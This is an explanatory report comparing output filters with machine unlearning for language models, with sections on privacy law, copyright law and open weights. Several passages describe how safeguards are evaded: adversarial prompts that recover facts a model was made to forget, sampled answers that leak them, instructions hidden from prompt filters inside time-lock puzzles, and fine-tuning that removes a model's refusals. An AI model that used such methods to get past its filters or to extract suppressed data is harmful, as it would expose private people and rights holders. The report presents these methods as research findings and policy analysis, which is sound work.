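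The calculation also assumes that a developer who retrains doesn't need a filter. The developer would probably still need one for information that users supply or that the chatbot finds on the web. If a filter is already running, blocking one more address costs almost nothing, while removing the address by retraining requires paying for a full training run.

With approximate unlearning, the twelve-model developer would spend $720,000 a year on monthly rounds. That is less than a 1% filter would cost at $1 billion of inference, but more than a simple list of blocked addresses would. A developer that prefers a classifier to approximate unlearning therefore probably has reasons other than cost, such as doubts about whether unlearning works or concern about damaging the model.

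## Tests that compare filters with unlearning

Apart from cost, the choice between filters and unlearning depends on what unlearning achieves that a filter doesn't. Two teams measured this in 2024 by testing both methods on the same tasks, using models that are now old. Researchers have since focused on whether unlearning really removes the information.

### Copied news articles and books

Wei and colleagues built a benchmark called CoTaEval for their 2024 paper on copyright. It tests whether a method can stop a model from reproducing a protected text while still allowing it to output facts from that text. The protected texts were CNN news articles and book chapters. The team gave a model the opening of each text, had it generate a continuation, and compared the result with the original.

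The researchers used eight measures of similarity, ranging from the longest sequence of shared words to closeness in meaning, and combined them into a win rate. This is the probability that a method copies less than another method picked at random, on a randomly chosen text and measure. The win rate ranks the methods but doesn't show how much text still leaked.

To test memorized text, the team trained Llama-2-7B-chat further on the news articles and then applied eight methods to it. Three of the four unlearning methods use gradient ascent. Gradient difference adds a retain set, and KL minimization keeps the model's predictions on other texts close to the original ones. The fourth, preference optimization, trains the model to prefer a different reply. Top-k perturbation adds random noise to the scores of the most likely tokens without changing the weights.

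The table's two columns on facts show F1 scores, which measure how many words the model's answers share with the correct answers. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Facts, protected articles | Facts, other news | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 19.6 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
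| Top-k perturbation | 28.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 14.7 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1 | 16.9 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| KL minimization | 61.4 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimization | 66.2 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 1.00 |

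No method did well on every measure. Preference optimization reduced copying the most, but it cut the score for facts in the protected articles by 30% and halved the conversation score. Gradient difference and KL minimization prevented copying nearly as well, but they cut the score for those facts by 58%. Their MMLU scores were below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models probably often failed to give a usable answer.

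MemFree, which blocks exact word sequences from a list, preserved most of the model's abilities but reduced copying only slightly. The model tended to add a space or misspell a word and then carry on copying. R-CAD, which steers the model away from a matching passage, reduced copying more but nearly halved the model's speed. Wei and colleagues also measured its scores for facts on the assumption that the system finds no matching passage when a user asks an ordinary question. When they simulated the worst case, in which the system always found the protected article, the score fell from 40.5 to 5.7.

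The system prompt looks like the best compromise, since it reduced copying more than most methods did and did not slow the model down. It still failed on some articles, where the model reproduced long passages. A publisher would care more about those failures than the average ranking.

Unlearning doesn't slow down answers, but it requires work beforehand. The team had to search for good settings for each method because the results depended heavily on the learning rate and the length of training.

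Wei and colleagues also tested text that a chatbot looks up while answering, which unlearning can't remove. They compared the remaining methods on two sizes of Llama 2. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Method | 7B, news | 70B, news | 7B, books | 70B, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 25.4 | 15.9 | 23.8 | 18.2 |
| System prompt | 59.1 | 28.4 | 43.5 | 26.3 |
| Top-k perturbation | 46.8 | 68.9 | 57.4 | 73.0 |
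| MemFree | 45.7 | 62.8 | 51.2 | 60.9 |

The system prompt came first for news on the smaller model, but on the larger one MemFree beat it by more than 30 points, so a developer can't assume that the best method for one model will also be best for another. MemFree lowered the score for facts in the protected articles by about 7 points on the smaller model and 8 on the larger. On the larger model, Top-k perturbation had the highest win rates but cut the score for those facts from 59.5 to 12.0.

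The test of memorized text has two other weaknesses. Training on the articles had already lowered the model's MMLU score from 48.2% to 35.3%, so the unlearning methods started with a damaged model. The test also left out NPO, which later proved much less destructive than gradient ascent in other experiments.

### Prompts and filters against fine-tuning

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) compared simple prompts and filters with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Most approximate unlearning methods are forms of fine-tuning. The researchers used three existing benchmarks and assumed that users would not try to trick the system.

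One benchmark asks 300 questions about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 rates how familiar the model seems with the books. Thaker and colleagues told Llama-2-7B to answer as if it had never known of the books, which halved its familiarity score. Twenty steps of fine-tuning lowered the score further. With the same prompt, the larger Llama-2-13B seemed less familiar with the books than the fine-tuned 7B model, and GPT-4 seemed less familiar still. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to fine-tuning, because nobody fine-tuned the larger models.

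The prompt also made the model worse at an unrelated task, even though it didn't change the weights. Llama-2-7B's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 57.7% to 18.9% when the prompt was present. A fine-tuned version scored 55.7%.

On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, a prompt made no difference to the answers. Filters that checked each answer worked much better. The researchers used GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B as filters by asking each model whether an answer concerned a listed author. They also trained a small classifier on top of Llama-2-7B and tested a plain search for authors' names. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of questions about forgotten authors that the system declined, and the second is the percentage of other questions that it answered correctly.

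| Authors to forget | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Trained classifier | Name search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0 / 99.8 | 82.5 / 75.3 | 97 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| 10 | 97.5 / 99.6 | 99.5 / 9.9 | 99 / 99 | 94 / 100 |
| 20 | 92.2 / 99.5 | 92.5 / 21.2 | 97 / 93 | 92 / 100 |

Llama-2-7B blocked nine in ten legitimate answers when ten authors were on the list, which made it almost useless. The trained classifier avoided this problem and ran on a single graphics card. The name search did so well because nearly every TOFU question contains the author's name. It would do worse with a home address, which can appear in an answer that names nobody.

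The third benchmark was WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. An output filter can't assess a one-letter answer, so the researchers used Llama-2-7B to check the questions. If Llama-2-7B classified a question as unsuitable for a general college exam, the system told the model under test to give a random wrong answer.

This filter lowered the model's biosecurity score from 63.7% to 47.5%, whereas RMU, the method that disrupts a model's activations, lowered it to 31.2%. Since guessing would score about 25%, RMU removed 84% of the model's advantage over guessing and the filter removed 42%. But the filter left the model far more useful to a virology student, because it kept most of its knowledge of virology, scoring 48.2% compared with 25.9% after RMU. Llama-2-7B had no special training as a filter, and a purpose-built classifier would probably catch more dangerous questions.

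Thaker and colleagues recommend checking new unlearning benchmarks with simple filters, because a benchmark can't show what unlearning adds if a search for names can get a top score on it. They also want measures that examine the weights, since most existing ones look only at a model's answers. They don't conclude that filters make unlearning unnecessary, but they found that fine-tuned models were more likely to invent facts about a forgotten subject, while prompted models more often declined to answer.

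### Facts recovered after unlearning

People who want forbidden information may try more than ordinary questions. On 30 November 2026, Microsoft Research described a test of this in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, based on work with researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The figures come from the underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026).

The researchers taught one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, about TOFU's invented authors, then used fine-tuning and prompt-based methods to make it forget some of them. In the first tests, which used ordinary questions, several fine-tuning methods scored above 0.91 on Forget Quality, TOFU's statistical comparison with a model that never learned about the forgotten authors. A score that high means the test detected no clear difference between the two models.

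The team then took the methods that had done well and tried to recover the facts with eight groups of adversarial prompts. Another language model gave each answer a leakage score, and the team calculated

attack success rate = (answers with a leakage score above 0.2) / (all answers to the adversarial prompts)

The success rate was 87.5% without unlearning and between 72.8% and 84.3% after it, depending on the method. The most resistant method prevented only about one in six of the leaks, and the least resistant about one in 27. The comparison with 87.5% matters more than the 84.3% highlighted in eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), because it shows how little protection unlearning added.

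The study also found that fine-tuning worked better than prompt-based methods as the number of facts to forget grew. This limits what developers can conclude from Thaker and colleagues' success with Harry Potter, where one instruction covered a single famous subject. It also fits with what happened when they tried to hide TOFU's fictitious authors with a prompt and failed. But the result doesn't overturn their findings about filters that check answers separately.

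A model with 3 billion weights may behave differently from a commercial chatbot, and the author biographies were artificial. The leakage threshold also looks low, so the success rate may include answers that revealed only part of a fact. Even so, the same model could pass a strict test on ordinary questions and fail badly when the questions changed.

### Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

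Suppose one model never learned a woman's address and another learned it but withholds it. Both might answer "I don't know" to a thousand questions, and a tester who sees only those answers can't tell the models apart. Asking more questions might not help if none of them gets the second model to reveal the address.

Testers often make this harder for themselves by recording only the answer a model considers most likely. Chatbots usually pick words with some randomness, so less likely answers appear too. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, in *Leak@k*, found that sensitive information reliably came back from almost all existing unlearning methods when they sampled answers this way. If a model reveals an address with probability p each time, the chance that it does so at least once in k attempts is

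1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sampled answer has a 5% chance of containing the address, 20 independent samples have a 64% chance of revealing it at least once. A tester who checked only the most likely answer might never see the address.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used real encyclopedic data and found that a model could often infer a fact that seemed erased from related facts it still knew, even if it held those with low confidence. The case of Lucy, whose location follows from two harmless sentences, therefore illustrates a practical problem, and a tester who asks only about the deleted sentence would miss it.

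Researchers can examine a model's internal calculations as well as its answers. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap did this in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They studied 23 publicly available models that had gone through unlearning, using the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. On the usual multiple-choice test, the models' scores had fallen towards the level of guessing.

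Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the four answers, without asking it to choose a letter. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

They also found how this knowledge stayed hidden in some of the models. The methods that scored best on the standard test made certain neurons (units inside the model that each produce one number) 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text. This kept the model from calculating the answer properly but left the knowledge in place. With gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it in layers near the end.

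凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same study, explains how the researchers checked these accounts. Each model had about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, restoring a few dozen to their state before unlearning made some suppressed answers rank first again. Infobae adds that restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. For two other methods, the researchers removed one direction from the model's activations, and the share of correct answers ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

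This evidence is stronger than the 14 of 23 result alone, because a model might rank a correct answer first just because it is worded better than the wrong ones. Wording doesn't as easily explain why a few particular neurons made such a difference. But the study doesn't show that the models could help anyone carry out an attack, and it provides less evidence about the nine models that didn't meet the criterion. It also didn't include Anthropic's commercial models.

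Testers can make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model retained information that the test itself supplied. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that many tests add information to the model, either in the prompt or through further training. If the model then answers correctly, testers can't be sure whether it retained the information or got it from the test. The paper also criticizes multiple-choice scores because they can depend on accidental patterns in the questions.

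In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearned models still held the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. They trained the models on some of those facts, then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy returned to as much as 88% of its level before unlearning. The new training didn't contain the answers, so they had probably remained in the weights.

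Such experiments take much more work than asking a list of questions, and testers don't agree on which to use. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) brought together 13 unlearning methods, 16 ways of evaluating them and three benchmarks, and published more than 450 saved models so that researchers could compare the tests as well as the methods. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still found no standard way to tell suppression from forgetting, and no standard benchmark for attackers who can inspect the weights and adapt their attacks to the unlearning method.

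Approximate unlearning lacks the guarantee that comes with retraining, so a developer who uses it can report only which attempts to recover the information failed. Many methods that are supposed to remove information seem to hide it instead, much as a filter does, which weakens a main argument for changing the weights.

### What filters outside the model cannot guarantee

Determined users have got past the safeguards on commercial chatbots. The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word* describes tests in August and September 2025 that recovered most of the first Harry Potter book from three of four models.

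Developers can respond to each failure by improving the filter, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, this can never produce a filter that works for every model.

Their main theorem is about filters that check prompts. For any program G that writes varied, innocent prompts, there is a second program G′, about as fast as G, and a language model M′ that produces harmful outputs in response to prompts from G′. A filter that runs much faster than M′ can't tell the two programs' prompts apart, so it has to let the harmful prompts through or block innocent ones as well.

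The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for hiding a message until someone has done a certain amount of computation. A harmful instruction inside such a puzzle looks like ordinary text to a filter that can't spend the time to solve it. The model has more time, so it can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved.
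- The filter uses much less computation than the model.
- The filter's designer can query the model, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights and architecture when it is in use.
- The innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the harmful ones among them.

Ball and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that the filter is weaker than the model. If a developer had an equally powerful filter that it trusted, it could use that filter in place of the model. The assumption also matches commercial practice, because developers try to make filters cheap. The low cost makes filters attractive, but it also leaves room for the attack.

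Another theorem covers filters that check the model's output, and it applies even if the filter uses more computation than the model. For any model M, there is another model M′ and a standard of harm such that M′ gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from those of M. The theorem matters when harm is difficult to recognize, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They accept that output filters are easy to build when the harm is obvious, so the theorem is less of a concern for a filter that looks for a known address or song lyric.

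The result also extends to filters that rewrite prompts as well as rejecting them, under different assumptions, which concern watermarks that survive editing. A further theorem shows that if the model cooperates with malicious users, for instance by sharing a secret key with them, even a filter with far more computing time can fail. This theorem needs a weaker cryptographic assumption, but few developers would expect their own model to cooperate with attackers.

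The theorems show that such models exist, though the researchers admit that the ones they construct behave in contrived ways. They argue that contrived weaknesses can become real, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw that experts had once considered theoretical. The proof rules out the general guarantee that developers would need if they relied on an external filter alone for something as dangerous as weapons knowledge, but it gives no estimate of how often a filter on an existing chatbot will fail.

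Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the inside of the model. Anthropic's linear probe has some of this access because it reads the model's activations, including any produced while the model works out a hidden instruction. The theorem about external filters therefore doesn't directly apply to the probe, which is a reason to prefer this design to a separate filter that receives only text, although the probe could still miss the instruction.

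A developer could combine a filter with unlearning, which changes the model itself. Suppose a filter stops 950 of 1,000 adversarial prompts. If the remaining 50 succeeded at the 87.5% rate that *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* measured without unlearning, about 44 would recover a fact. With the most resistant unlearning method, the success rate was 72.8%, so about 36 would. This calculation assumes that prompts that get past the filter are no better than others at defeating unlearning. Adding unlearning would therefore prevent about eight more leaks per 1,000 attempts, which the developer would have to weigh against any damage to the model's other abilities.

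## What privacy and copyright law accepts

A developer that already filters outputs has less reason to use unlearning too if the law treats blocking as enough. Some European privacy regulators accept filters under certain conditions. In copyright law, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions in November 2025 about whether a model's weights can contain an illegal copy.

### The right to erasure

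Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can require a company to delete her personal data if, for example, the company no longer needs it, she has withdrawn her consent, or the company had no legal right to use it. She can also object for reasons specific to her situation if the company relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. The company must then stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

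A woman who finds her home address in a chatbot's answers would probably use this last route, since developers who collect text from the web rarely ask for consent. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal obligations and some research, so a politician could have trouble getting a developer to erase information about a criminal conviction from a chatbot.

The law is less clear about what the company has to delete. Bogen and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers often assume Article 17 covers trained models as well as training data, but that this is still debated. They think requiring a company to delete a whole model at one person's request would be an extreme reading of the law, since the model also learned from data about thousands of other people.

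### Whether a model contains personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain no personal data, nobody can demand that the developer erase any from them.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models don't store personal data, so people's data protection rights can't apply to the model itself (HmbBfDI, 2024). They can still apply to an AI system's inputs and outputs. On this view, the woman could demand that the chatbot stop revealing her address, but not that the developer change the weights.

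The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected this as a general rule in December 2024. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, another word for weights, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal them. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

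- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain the data by asking the model questions, whether intentionally or not.

Regulators must consider every method people are reasonably likely to use, taking into account its cost and the available technology. They decide case by case, and may require less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one open to the public.

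A filter can make a model's outputs less likely to reveal personal data, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights from extracting that data directly. The EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model too, so a filter alone may not make a model anonymous. France's regulator, the CNIL, seems somewhat more willing to take filters into account. It recommends "robust filters" in the surrounding system as one way to prevent the processing of personal data. But it also considers that large language models generally contain personal data, because they can answer questions about people, especially public figures.

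Organizations that responded to a consultation by Germany's federal regulator in the summer of 2025 also disagreed about whether language models are anonymous. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) reports that two-thirds wanted to judge each model by its risks. One-sixth thought language models were always anonymous, which contradicts the EDPB, and one-sixth thought they never were.

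### The comparison with search engines

European law already allows search engines to suppress information without deleting it. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice ruled that people can require Google to remove certain links from search results for their name. The linked pages stay online, and other searches can still lead to them.

The CNIL had ordered Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide, but in September 2019 the Court held that EU law requires removal only from the versions for EU member states. Google must also prevent, or at least seriously discourage, users in the EU from finding the links by searching for the person's name. The Court therefore accepted that some determined users would still find the page.

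BVDW (2025), a German digital industry association, argues that blocking a chatbot's output follows the same logic. It says developers can't delete or correct information inside a language model after training, and that people's rights apply to the output users receive. BVDW's members benefit from this interpretation. The association also claims there is no real-world evidence of a significant risk that private information appearing only marginally in training data can be extracted. In the federal regulator's consultation, 37% of the answers described the risk of extracting personal data as real or high, and 27% as low.

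The comparison works fairly well for the woman with the address. But Google's search results link to pages that other people published, and she can also ask those publishers to take the pages down. When a chatbot reveals her address from its weights, the developer trained the model on it, and she has nobody else to ask. The 2019 ruling also did not consider language models, so it does not establish that a filter satisfies Article 17.

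### What regulators say about filters

The conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities (DSK) warned in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (May 2024) that filtering unwanted outputs is "nicht generell eine Löschung" (not generally an erasure) under Article 17. The data behind the output could still be available to the model in a form that relates to a person. The DSK added that filters can nevertheless help protect people affected by a particular output. Hamburg's authority belongs to the DSK, but two months later it published its own view, which differed on what there was to erase.

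In July 2024, the CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) advised developers who still had the training data to consider retraining "whenever it is not disproportionate", and did not mention output filters. The CNIL announced its final recommendations in February 2025 in *AI and GDPR* (2025). The English version dated 5 January 2026, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), still calls retraining the most effective technique, but now also recommends filters when retraining would be disproportionate, whether temporarily or permanently.

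The CNIL decides what is proportionate by weighing the sensitivity of the data and the harm from revealing them against the cost and difficulty of the remedy. In one of its two examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a language model that draws on many public sources, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is very expensive. In the other, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, and the company must in principle offer a solution. The woman's request is closer to the insurance example, since her address is private and strangers could use it to find her.

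The CNIL accepts filters only if the company shows that they are "sufficiently effective and robust (i.e. they cannot be circumvented)". Applied literally, this standard would probably rule out every filter for a broad subject, because users have often got past the safeguards on commercial chatbots. It is also stricter than the standard the Court set for Google, which only has to seriously discourage people from finding a link. A company that filters one address could come closer to meeting the CNIL's standard, because it can test most of the ways people write the address.

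The CNIL also prefers general rules to a list of people who have asked for removal. Under a general rule, a filter might detect and replace any personal details in an answer before the user sees it. A company that needs a list must keep it secure and check whether the filter reveals who is on it. If a chatbot answers questions about everyone in a village except one woman, a user could guess that she objected and that the training data probably included her. Hutson and colleagues describe a similar weakness in SISA, which retrains only part of a model. Someone with copies of the model from before and after the retraining could compare them to find out whose data the developer deleted.

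Filters also make it easier to meet the legal time limits. A company normally has one month to respond to a request and can take two more if the request is complex. A developer that retrains once a year would often miss this deadline if it waited to retrain, so the CNIL suggests using a filter until then. When the developer retrains, it should send customers the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it.

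The CNIL may not accept filters indefinitely. It warns companies that if unlearning improves, they may have to grant removal requests that they can now refuse. Research that makes removal cheap and reliable would therefore also weaken the legal case for blocking.

The EDPB mentions output filters as a safeguard that can help a developer rely on legitimate interests to process personal data. The developer must show that people's rights do not override those interests, and filters can help its case by reducing the harm. The EDPB treats such safeguards as additional to what the GDPR already requires. It also lists techniques applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". It does not say that either approach by itself satisfies a valid erasure request.

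The UK has its own version of Article 17, and the EDPB's opinions do not bind the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO consulted in 2024 on how developers could build people's rights into generative AI.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding to the GDPR a rule much like the CNIL's for especially sensitive data, such as health information. A developer that found such data in a model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The proposal would give blocking a clear legal basis only in such cases.

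Most respondents to the German consultation already preferred blocking. To handle requests for access, correction or erasure, 76% favoured system-level measures, which included filters and further training that teaches a model to withhold personal data. Only 4% considered machine unlearning usable, which was probably a single respondent, since Bortnikov and Gosten evaluated 30 submissions. Respondents said system-level measures treat the symptoms but are the only practical option at present. These are the respondents' views, not the regulator's, and more than half of the submissions came from businesses and their associations.

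OpenAI's promise to keep details out of ChatGPT's responses is consistent with this preference, but the CNIL would want OpenAI to be clearer. The CNIL recommends that companies tell people whether they have applied a request to the training data or to the model, especially when the model will not change immediately.

Hutson and colleagues are stricter than the regulators who accept filters. They say suppression conceals information rather than deleting it, and they consider exact or formally guaranteed unlearning mandatory for strict compliance. They also acknowledge that current methods can meet the wording of privacy law without achieving its purpose, because a retrained model may still infer the deleted facts. Someone who mainly wants her address to stay private could therefore be better off with a good filter than with unlearning, even though unlearning is the stronger remedy legally.

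### The music publishers' agreement with Anthropic

Copyright holders have accepted blocking in at least one case, though for only part of their complaint. Universal Music, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over its use of song lyrics for training and Claude's reproduction of those lyrics in its answers.

The publishers asked the court for an order restricting Anthropic while the case continued. In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement on the outputs that required Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. If the publishers found the guardrails weren't working, they could notify Anthropic, which would have to investigate and respond.

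The agreement left the dispute about training open, and Anthropic did not admit any wrongdoing. In March 2025 Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics during the case, because the publishers had not shown that it would cause them irreparable harm. Anthropic therefore had to keep its filters working, but it did not have to change any weights while the case continued.

A filter also helped Anthropic in a separate case brought by book authors. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. He noted that Anthropic had placed software between users and the model so that no infringing text reached users. The authors didn't claim that any had, and Alsup wrote that their case would have been different if infringing text had reached users. A filter may therefore help US developers defend a model's training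 as well as its answers.

### Whether weights can be an illegal copy

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to short, simple prompts. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law.

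OpenAI argued that its models learn from the whole training set and don't store particular texts. The court held that a text can be present in the weights even if it exists only as probabilities, as long as someone can extract it. German law lets companies copy works to analyse them automatically, but the court found that this exception did not cover memorized lyrics. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, rather than the user who typed the prompt.

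The High Court in London had reached a different conclusion a week earlier, in a case that the photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI. Getty accused the company of using its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It also dropped its main copyright claim about the outputs, partly because Stability AI had given it what it could have won on that claim by blocking the prompts in question.

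The court still had to decide whether Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by making the model available there. Justice Joanna Smith ruled that an infringing copy need not be a physical object, but that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won a small part of its separate trade mark claim because some generated images contained its watermark.

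The Munich and London courts applied different laws to different facts, so their rulings don't conflict as much as they seem to. The Munich court had outputs that closely matched the lyrics, while the London court found that the model contained no copies of the photographs. But their reasoning has very different consequences for a developer that relies on filters. Under the Munich ruling, the copy in the weights infringes copyright even if a filter stops ChatGPT from displaying the lyrics, so OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics or get a licence. Under the London ruling, a model that stores no copies is not an infringing copy, and the developer can deal with infringing outputs by blocking them.

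Copyright holders could also find the Munich ruling hard to use against a developer with good filters. GEMA got ChatGPT to produce the lyrics, which proved that the models had memorized them. If a filter had blocked every attempt, GEMA might have needed access to the models to prove it.

The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed with it and was considering its next steps. In December 2025, Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

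### Orders to delete a whole model

A regulator can also make a company delete a model and start again. US lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has used it in several settlements.

In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had to delete face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The FTC had accused it of misleading users about face recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms based on data its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete face recognition models based on images of its customers.

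The FTC has not always made companies delete their algorithms. In a 2019 dissent cited by Hutson and colleagues, Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that a settlement over children's privacy on YouTube let Google keep its algorithms. All of these cases concerned more specialized systems than a modern chatbot, whose developer might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

European regulators can also order a company to delete a model. The EDPB lists milder measures, such as a fine, a temporary limit on processing, or erasing the unlawfully used data. If erasing part of the dataset is impossible, the regulator may order the company to delete the whole dataset, the model, or both. It must consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It can also consider that the company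 could fix the problem by retraining.

A developer that can reliably remove data is in a better position than one that can only block outputs, because it can offer the regulator an alternative to losing the model. Achille and colleagues point out that if the model is divided as in SISA, the developer can drop the affected part without retraining anything, though the rest may give less accurate answers.

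The EDPB also addresses models that were trained unlawfully on personal data and then made anonymous. If the company can show that running the model no longer involves personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and the original violation should not make the use unlawful. A filter would meet this standard only if regulators accepted that nobody could reasonably get the data out of the model, even with direct access to it.

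Copyright law can lead to similar orders, because US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. The New York Times asked for this in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Its demand covers training sets and models that contain its articles, so whether OpenAI has to destroy a model could depend on whether the weights hold a copy.

### Demands that a filter cannot meet

If a developer had no legal basis for collecting and using a person's data, filtering the model's outputs does not make that lawful. The person can ask the developer to delete the data even if no chatbot ever reveals it, and a regulator can order deletion without a request. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) also expects a company that uses another developer's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, not just whether its answers seem harmless.

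The same applies to works that a developer obtained illegally. Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books but did not excuse it for downloading millions of pirated copies. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require it to delete or retrain its models, so the case did not lead to unlearning, even though no output filter could have remedied the illegal downloading.

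The case for removal is clearest when training images are illegal. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. Filtering outputs or deleting the links doesn't undo the training of existing models, so a developer that wanted a model that wasn't trained on the images would have to train a new one without them.

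If a chatbot falsely describes someone as a criminal, that person has a right to rectification under Article 16 of the GDPR. The CNIL accepts filters for such requests on the same conditions as for erasure, and blocking the false statement would at least prevent further harm. But a filter that only blocks can't supply the correct information. The DSK suggests that a company could correct the data or train the model further, and the second option would change the weights.

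## Published weights and removal before training

When a developer hosts a model on its own computers, its filters check every question and answer. If the developer publishes the weights, as with an open-weight model, anyone can download them and run the model without a filter. Open-weight models are therefore the clearest case for keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights. The most promising way to do that so far is to remove the knowledge from the training data before training.

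### Safeguards that users can remove

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model runs on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes. OpenAI acknowledges that attackers could train the models further to stop them refusing requests, and that it could not add safeguards or revoke access afterward. A company that builds a product on gpt-oss can install its own filters, but someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to install any.

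Refusal training stays in a model's published weights, but users can undo it with further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. OpenAI trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI also trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser. On one set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version outscored human experts.

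Other groups that publish models take a similar view. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company did not treat refusals as a durable safeguard for its Inkling models because users can remove them. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, says in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that suppression is plausibly effective only when people use a model exclusively through interfaces that the developer monitors.

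Approximate unlearning has the same weakness, since further training often brings the knowledge back. A model that never learned the knowledge should be harder to attack, because the attacker would have to teach it from the beginning.

### How developers filter training data

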